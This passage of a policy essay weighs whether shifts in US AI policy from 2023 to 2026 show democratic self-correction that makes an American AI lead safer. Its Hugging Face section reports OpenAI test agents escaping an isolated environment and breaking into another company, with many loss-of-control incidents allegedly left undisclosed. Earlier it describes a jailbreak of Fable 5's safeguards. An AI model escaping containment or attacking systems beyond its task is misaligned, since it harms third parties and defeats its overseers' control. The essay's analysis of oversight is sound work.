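# Democratic policy reversibility as an argument for trusting an American AI lead

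## What the United States changed in its AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable AI, and much of the debate on AI policy is about which country should be ahead. One argument for preferring the United States is that a democracy can notice its mistakes and undo them. The US government has changed course on AI several times since 2023. Some people take this as proof that the country can correct itself, while others take it as proof that nobody can count on its rules.

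*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. An *American AI lead* means that developers based in the United States have the most capable models, ahead of China's by months or more. A *policy reversal* occurs when a government withdraws or replaces its own earlier rule or stance, for any reason. A president who scraps a predecessor's rule because the other party wrote it has reversed policy, and so has one who drops a plan under pressure from lobbyists.

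A *correction* is a policy reversal that responds to evidence of an error and reduces that error. *Volatility* is frequent policy reversal, whether or not each change is an improvement. The American record has plenty of dates and documents, which are enough to prove reversals but not to show how many were corrections. Proving a correction is much harder because it requires showing that the old policy was a mistake, that evidence of the mistake influenced the decision, and that the new policy does better.

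### Why an executive order is easier to undo than a statute

Most of the large changes came by executive order, a US president's directive to the government. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and that president or a later one can revoke it without Congress. A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and then the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. Repealing a statute takes the same steps, which is why many statutes stay in force after their supporters lose the majority.

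Orders are also weak because of their standard closing provisions. Donald Trump's AI orders of January 2025 and June 2026 both end with a clause under which they create no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company or campaign group that has come to rely on one cannot sue under it to keep it in place. The same provisions limit both orders to existing law and to money that Congress has already granted. An order can direct how agencies use their existing powers, but it cannot give them new ones.

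Revoking an order does not automatically withdraw any regulations that agencies have written under it. To withdraw a regulation, an agency must usually first publish a proposal and take public comments. In 2026 the government also used less formal measures than orders, including letters to a single company and requests with no stated legal basis. Officials can issue or withdraw these in a day.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

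President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerns civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 was the part that applied to frontier developers. There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents place demands on industry for national defence, to make companies report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large general-purpose models that pose a serious risk to security, such as those that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding software vulnerabilities automatically, or evade human control through deception.

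Companies that were building such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about their training runs and how they protected them. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, or structured testing for flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report whatever they had found on a short list of dangers, which included biological weapons, self-replication, and the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities.

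Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order set provisional reporting thresholds based on computing power. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. (A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.) The section also required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. These provisions dealt only with gathering information and gave the government no power to block a model's release.

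The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do the testing for this work. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and just under fifteen months after it was issued. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, once the agency's guide to the order, is now a single sentence stating when the order was issued and rescinded.

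Three days later Trump signed the replacement, executive order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, whose stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers on technology, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of that policy. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. Trump also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order created no new reporting duty to replace the old one.

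Export controls, which are government restrictions on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, went through a similar change. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended them to model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Trump administration also changed the terms for selling AI chips to China more than once.

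In June 2025 the Commerce Department, now under Secretary Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government continued to test AI models under the new name. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, was one of the developers that worked with it on this testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) refers to nearly two years of joint work on testing models before release, so the work began under the Biden administration and continued after the president and the institute's name changed.

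By the end of 2025 the administration had turned its attention to states that were writing their own AI laws. On 11 December Trump signed executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly, mainly by having the Justice Department challenge state laws in court. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. States kept legislating, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models. Permanently replacing state law would take an act of Congress. In March 2026 the administration published a framework for such an act, which covers matters such as child protection, creators' rights and free speech, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). At the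 start of June a bipartisan bill to suspend certain state AI laws was still a discussion draft.

### The turn of spring 2026

Up to this point, the Trump administration's changes had all reduced the demands on developers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Mythos Preview, and said it would limit the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) credits it in particular with leading the White House to "reverse course and back some safety measures". Anthropic says its staff worked with the government for about ten weeks, up to the end of June, on the approach that became the next executive order, which would mean the work began in the second half of April.

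Biden's drafters had listed the capability that caused the alarm, automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, as an example of what made a model dangerous. Companies had to report test results on it until January 2025.

Officials drafted an executive order, but infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing programme should be delayed it for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony, saying that he did not like "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology industry leaders. According to Newsday (2026), Trump feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological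 lead.

Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences from the May draft. The signed order cuts the government's maximum time with a new model from 90 days to 30 (some in the industry had pushed for 14), and it adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) focuses on the shorter period. Most of the rest seems unchanged. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony.

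Executive order 14409 is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it deals with defending government networks, and it sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where industry and agencies can pool and patch the software vulnerabilities they find. Section 3 concerns new models, and it works like this:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
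2. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and the defence of military networks, decides with those tests which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer who chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

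Newsday and other news outlets reported that the 30 days come before a model's public release. In the text, they come before the model's earlier release to trusted partners, and Trump set no length for the stage between that release and the public one. A developer who followed the full scheme could therefore wait much longer than a month to release a model to the public. But the scheme is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

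One of the sharpest policy changes in this period came within a single administration. Trump ended compulsory reporting of safety tests on his first day back in office. Less than seventeen months later, he was asking developers to let the government examine their models before release, and had given an intelligence agency the job of deciding which models mattered. The president and the majority party in Congress had not changed, and the midterm elections were still five months away. The White House did not describe this as a reversal. In the opening section of the June order, it takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years, then says that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations".

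### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the government imposed a mandatory requirement on Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On Friday 12 June Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so late that evening it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

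Researchers at Amazon set this off by reporting that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It said that every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the danger was slight. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government did not publish its order at the time.

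Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence to export something other companies may export freely. Mayer Brown's lawyers found this use unprecedented in several respects. The department based the letter on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against diversion to foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also held that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The military-intelligence rule is limited to particular countries, including China and Russia, but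 the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown acknowledged that the models' reported capabilities gave the department's fears a factual basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

The Commerce Department took its authority from an eight-year-old statute, so Section 3(c) of the June order did not prevent any of this. Trump had promised only that the order's own section on frontier models would not serve as authority for licensing.

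The controls lasted 18 days and ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, a third letter ended the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that a licence is "no longer required". Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and continued negotiating with the government over the other partners.

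In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. By the company's figures, the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic had also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards), and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

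### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, which reported the request on 25 June, described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general. The day before, Lutnick had spoken with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

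OpenAI complied, and on 26 June about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6, each with government approval. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected terms this tight. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was limiting access at the government's request and did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default".

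The limited release of GPT-5.6 ended within two weeks. CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that the model would go public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) includes both this account and the White House's denial. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said. The official added that companies alone decide timing and scope, and cited Trump's June order as proof. If that is right, the government never legally restricted GPT-5.6 and had no restriction to lift. Neither side has pointed to a statute, order or letter behind the request, but for 13 days only customers with government approval could use the model.

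### Late summer and autumn 2026

Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the administration announced that it had met the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose what the document contained or when companies would start to use it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent in edits in late July. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Forlini (2026) wrote that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 would have been handled any differently under the finished framework.

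The president's statements on AI varied over the following months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he signed a safety accord at the White House with the heads of companies that build AI. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. Under the accord, each company will maintain strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

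The accord is voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that he likened it to a constitution. The signatories allowed that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, told reporters at the same event that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

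On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. (Trump has been trying to rename AI in general "super intelligence".) Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes Trump's social media post, which says the group's task is to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of Americans.

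In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two remarks can be reconciled, since a president can accept some guardrails and still reject strict ones. The word "hoax" is harder to reconcile with either, though none of these statements changed a rule.

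### The changes in order

Only the two January 2025 entries in the table directly followed a change of president. All later entries come from one administration, and more than half of the table's entries fall within five months of 2026. None of the entries is a new statute.

| Date | Change | Legal instrument | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Developers of the largest models must report training runs, security measures and safety tests | Executive order 14110, under the Defense Production Act | President Biden |
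| 20 January 2025 | End of Biden's order | Presidential revocation | President Trump |
| 23 January 2025 | Agencies to undo actions under Biden's order that hinder AI "dominance" | Executive order 14179 | President Trump |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Departmental decision | Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 11 December 2025 | Federal action against state AI laws | Executive order 14365 | President Trump |
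| 21 May 2026 | Postponement of an order with a review of up to 90 days | None (unsigned draft) | President Trump |
| 2 June 2026 | Voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days | Executive order 14409 | President Trump |
| 12 June 2026 | Licence requirement for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Is-informed" letter under export control law | Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 25–26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 approved companies | Request, with no stated legal basis | Two White House offices |
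| 26 June 2026 | Exemption of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Second letter | Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 30 June 2026 | End of the licence requirement for both models | Third letter | Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
| 7–9 July 2026 | Public launch of GPT-5.6 | None; the White House denies that it gave permission | OpenAI, after tests by CAISI |
| 3 August 2026 | Completion of the voluntary framework, unpublished | Framework under executive order 14409 | Federal agencies and the White House |
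| 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board committees at the signatory companies | Voluntary accord | President Trump and six company leaders |
| 4 October 2026 | Creation of the Super Intelligence Force | Announcement on social media | President Trump |

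## The case that democratic self-correction makes an American lead safer

Anyone who values stable rules will find little to admire in the American changes of 2023 to 2026. The case for an American lead starts from a different worry. If the leading country is going to get AI policy wrong anyway, the wisdom of its first rules matters less than how soon it can replace them. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

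1. Whichever country leads in AI will make serious mistakes with it.
2. Democracies find and undo their mistakes more reliably than autocracies, where the people cannot vote their rulers out.
3. Mistakes about AI stay fixable long enough for that difference to matter.

Conclusion: an American lead is safer than a Chinese one.

Few people dispute that mistakes will happen. Most of the criticism is aimed at the premise that democracies correct them better, partly because it makes a claim about both the United States and China. Some critics doubt that American reversals follow evidence of error, as they would have to in order to count as correction rather than volatility. Others doubt that China is any worse at correcting itself. Others argue that constant reversals weaken the agencies that would have to notice mistakes. Some people accept that American checks on power work now but expect them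 to fail once a president or a company controls much more powerful AI.

Some critics dispute the premise that mistakes stay fixable, arguing that correction will come too late for the AI developments that matter most. Others accept the argument only if governments slow down the irreversible steps.

The value of correcting policy faster depends on how long the damage stays fixable. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States needs one year to correct a bad AI policy and China needs three. If the damage would become permanent after five years, both countries fix it in time, and the American advantage is two fewer years of harm. If it would become permanent after six months, both are too late to prevent that. The faster country escapes a permanent loss that the slower one suffers only if the deadline falls between one and three years. The argument therefore needs some estimate of how long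 these deadlines are in AI, and the history of democracies cannot provide one.

### How a democracy corrects a mistake

Correction takes four steps:

1. Exposure: reporters, courts, whistleblowers or independent researchers find the mistake and make it public.
2. Transmission: the news reaches people with the power to act, through hearings, lawsuits, official inquiries or their own staff.
3. Pressure or replacement: officials change their minds because they fear losing the next election, or voters replace them.
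4. Change of rule: the government adopts a better policy and puts it into effect.

If any step fails, the process stops. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 41% of the time. Voters can also elect a new government that changes the rules when nobody has exposed a mistake, which reverses policy without correcting an error.

The idea that this ability matters more than good judgement goes back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832. In *Democracy in America* (1835) he found American laws often defective and American officials often mediocre, but he admired the Americans' ability to make repairable mistakes. He observed that officials who misused power in a democracy seldom kept it for long. But he warned that democracies learn the truth only from experience,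 and that many nations would perish while they waited for the results of their errors. He counted the absence of powerful neighbours among America's advantages, and a country in an AI race with China has less room for error of that kind.

The philosopher Karl Popper defined democracy as a system in which the people can remove their government without bloodshed. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that political thinkers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, and should have asked how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage. His argument does not require voters to be wise, and they may well choose a worse government next time. He also favoured reform in small steps, because after a small change people can tell what went wrong and correct it. That advice is hard to follow with AI because its abilities grow so quickly.

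Popper argued largely from principle, while the economist Amartya Sen offered evidence that covers exposure, transmission and electoral pressure together. Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. A free press gives early warning of hunger, and a government that must face voters and an opposition has a strong reason to act on the warning. Democracies tend to be rich, but Sen pointed out that the pattern also holds in poor ones, such as India and Botswana. He mainly contrasted them with China during the famine of 1958 to 1961, when the government kept its disastrous policies for three years and no newspaper or opposition party could attack them.

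Sen also pointed out that the mechanism works badly against chronic undernourishment, because it's less dramatic than famine and easier for politicians to ignore. India has had no major famine since independence, but chronic undernourishment has remained common there. If AI is similar, a democracy will respond better to a sudden disaster than to a slow harm, such as companies gradually giving up human checks on what their systems do.

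The historian Yuval Noah Harari relates these ideas more closely to AI in his book *Nexus* (2024). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he describes a dictatorship as a network that sends all information to one centre, where one person makes the decisions. A democracy spreads both information and decisions among companies, associations and private individuals, and it keeps strong "self-correcting mechanisms" for mistakes made at the centre. He attributes the collapse of the Soviet Union to this difference, saying that officials in Moscow could not process so much information fast enough and made bad economic decisions that nothing in the system corrected. The contrast is one of degree. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary in Philosophy Now, describes democracy as "largely" self-correcting and totalitarianism as largely not.

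AI could weaken this old advantage, because a computer can process far more information than a group of planners can. Harari answers that AI systems make mistakes too, and that a dictatorship relying on one would still have no way to correct it. He does not think elections are enough on their own, because a ruler who controls the courts and the media can easily manipulate the vote, and many dictators keep elections as a façade. Speaking before the 2024 American election, he called it a gamble because one candidate, Donald Trump, had previously been unwilling to give up power.

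### Who applies the argument to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, appeals to error correction in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on where AI is heading. Most of his case for an American lead is military. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, to give whoever has it an overwhelming advantage in war. But he also supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so prefers to trust "mechanisms of error correction, experimentation, competition, and adaption". He denies that he fears dictators merely because "our values are better". The appeal to error correction is attractive because readers can accept it without believing that the American government is wise or good.

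Aschenbrenner also gives a reason to think that mistakes would stay fixable, which is that a long lead would leave time to correct them. He argues that the United States could use a two-year lead to stop for six months at a dangerous moment and work on safety, whereas if it led by only two months, fear of China would push it to race on.

His essay also contains a serious difficulty for his own argument: he wants the United States to reach superintelligence first because it can correct its errors, but he describes a technology that could end that ability in whichever country gets it. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, with robotic police and soldiers who never rebel and AI that checks every citizen for disloyalty. He adds that anyone with such power would be terribly tempted to crush opposition, and he can only hope that the American constitutional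 tradition would prevail.

Erich Grunewald made a less dramatic case in April 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. He was replying to Tomás B. (2025), who had asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* why he should prefer artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) from the American government to AGI from the Chinese Communist Party. Without judging whose values are better, Grunewald argued that censorship and state control of the media would make AI development in China less transparent, so the world would be less likely to hear of "warning shots, wrongheaded decisions, reckless behaviour". His example was the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. He conceded that America had also built the atomic bomb in secret, in the Manhattan Project, but noted that this was long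 ago. He also thought that American voters, courts, journalists and nonprofits might improve regulation, hold a government AI project to responsible decisions, or stop someone from using early AGI to seize power.

Another commenter answered that leading AI companies are equally opaque wherever they are, because they publish little. That seems too strong given the events of 2026, but the commenter did identify a weak point. Even a free press can report only what it can find out, and much of what matters in AI happens inside a few companies.

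Grunewald saw a limit to this argument. He thought people were usually choosing between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and China getting it 3 to 6 months after, and rarely between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. If so, an American lead only delays China's mistakes, and its value depends on what the United States does with the extra months.

Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, also argues that democracies expose their mistakes. In *The future of emerging technologies*, a Stanford Engineering podcast interview from November 2025, she accepts that a fast race will bring mistakes and says "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", with congressional hearings and investigative reporting. She predicts that China would hide them. This is one of her reasons for favoring light regulation, because she thinks a country that exposes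 mistakes needs fewer rules in advance. But hearings and reporting only reveal a mistake. Somebody then has to write a better rule, and a standing preference for few rules makes that harder.

Others argue that an American lead is safer because US governments change. In the 2025 discussion, Afterimage, a non-American commenter, thought the best argument for the United States was that Trump would be gone in under four years and replaced by someone "much more ethical". But Afterimage also expected governments to take control of AI projects as the technology became powerful, and was pessimistic about the outcome if that happened within those four years. In the same thread, Jackson Wagner argued that America would get a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone locked in the long-term future, while China might get none. In a separate LessWrong discussion in 2026, one participant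 asked others not to confuse the current US government with the US state, since governments there change often. The person who started that discussion replied that American foreign policy stays fairly constant between administrations. If that's right, a change of president is a less reliable remedy than it seems.

Anthropic's argument looks similar but does not depend on democracies being better than autocracies at fixing their mistakes. *2028*, a policy paper the company published in May 2026, calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It holds that responsibility for the rules on AI should rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes", and that AI could free dictators from their dependence on human enforcers. The paper also proposes tighter export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

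None of these people cites the reversals in American AI policy since 2023 as a reason for trust. That argument seems to have no prominent advocate in print, although it is easy to infer from what they do say. It is also harder to defend than Wagner's, which requires only that Americans can change direction. Anyone who treats the policy changes as evidence of self-correction must show that those changes fixed something.

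### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real case makes the four steps easier to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents, which are programs that use a model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

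Exposure went fairly well. Hugging Face published its own findings, and OpenAI let in outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is hard to imagine a similar investigation at a Chinese company with the results made public.

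But the researchers were there because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they mention. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI later admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had told the public about 27. If the complaint is accurate, voluntary disclosure had revealed only about a third of the incidents.

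Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House of Representatives had a bill ready that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senators from both parties demanded information from the company (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*), as did a coalition of 15 states (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that the Republicans' participation was unusual given the White House's opposition to regulation.

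LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a September report that three senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, were working on an AI safety bill. People close to the talks said the main reason for the effort was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

Electoral pressure is harder to assess. The midterm elections took place less than four months after the break-in, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and the president was not on the ballot. Politicians plainly thought the subject worth their time in an election year, but this is only a weak sign of pressure because announcing a bill or a caucus takes little effort.

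The case has not reached the last step, a change of rule. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, including one that would make developers of advanced AI report incidents and accept outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor. OpenAI had voluntarily slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), but it can undo these measures at any time, without new evidence. The accord that Trump and the companies signed at the end of September was also voluntary.

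A company also made the original error at Hugging Face. The case counts as a democracy correcting its policy only if the federal government made a mistake too, and the most likely one is that it had no binding rule on how companies must contain dangerous models during testing. On 24 September, the attorneys general of 25 states and territories asked Congress to fill roughly that gap with mandatory federal oversight of safety testing. They also wanted government investigators to have direct access to company records after an incident, which would let investigators proceed without the company's consent.

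Without waiting for Congress, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on the 30th and sued the company on 16 November, 118 days after it had announced the break-in. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit can bring more to light, since a court can order a company to hand over documents. It also puts pressure on OpenAI without the need for an election. But Bonta is enforcing existing California laws, and even a complete victory would leave federal policy unchanged.

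### Companies, not voters, hold the lead

The Hugging Face case also raises an objection to the whole argument. An "American lead" in AI is the lead of a few companies. Voters did not choose OpenAI's directors and cannot remove them, so Popper's test seems to apply to the wrong institution. Russ Altman, the Stanford professor who interviewed Rice, told her that four or five companies have most of the power in AI, and that government and universities control them only "a little bit". Rice was content for the companies to lead, provided that government stayed in constant conversation with them, and she expected their leaders to behave as good citizens. That may be true of the people she knows, but relying on it means trusting the companies, and the argument for an American lead was not supposed to depend on that kind of trust.

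A better reply is that the companies remain subject to law. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models the same day. California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI did not need an AI statute either. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that long-standing prohibitions on harming the public and on deceptive business apply even if OpenAI's technology is new.

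The law's force will depend on what the court orders. The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It would be far larger if the court counted every customer the company had misled. More seriously, Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he calls illegal and give up any profit from them. The court has not yet ruled, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and been open about what happened.

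Chinese companies also answer to their state, so the reply cannot depend on legal control alone. It depends on people outside the national government being able to use American law when that government is unwilling to act, and to sue the government when it has made the mistake itself. Bonta holds an elected state office and does not report to the president, whose administration has spent much of its time trying to stop states from regulating AI. In June, an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the Commerce Department's order.

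That gives voters real but indirect influence over the companies, mostly after the damage is done. California's suit would also bind only one developer. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained to the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found, Boone reports. If he is right, the remedy is a rule that covers all of them, which a lawsuit against OpenAI cannot produce.

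## The reply that correction may come too late

Critics of the self-correction argument start from the fact that a president can reverse a policy quickly but cannot change what happened while it was in force. The inquiries, lawsuits and bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in, for example, may prevent another one, but they cannot undo the first.

Critics of this argument can accept that the United States corrects its policy errors, and even that it does so faster than China. They argue that the most dangerous kinds of AI will do irreversible damage, which no later policy can undo without intolerable harm or expense, before any government can put a better policy into effect. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, warns that countries which drop their safety rules to win the AI race are competing to push "a button we cannot un-push".

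### What a later government could undo

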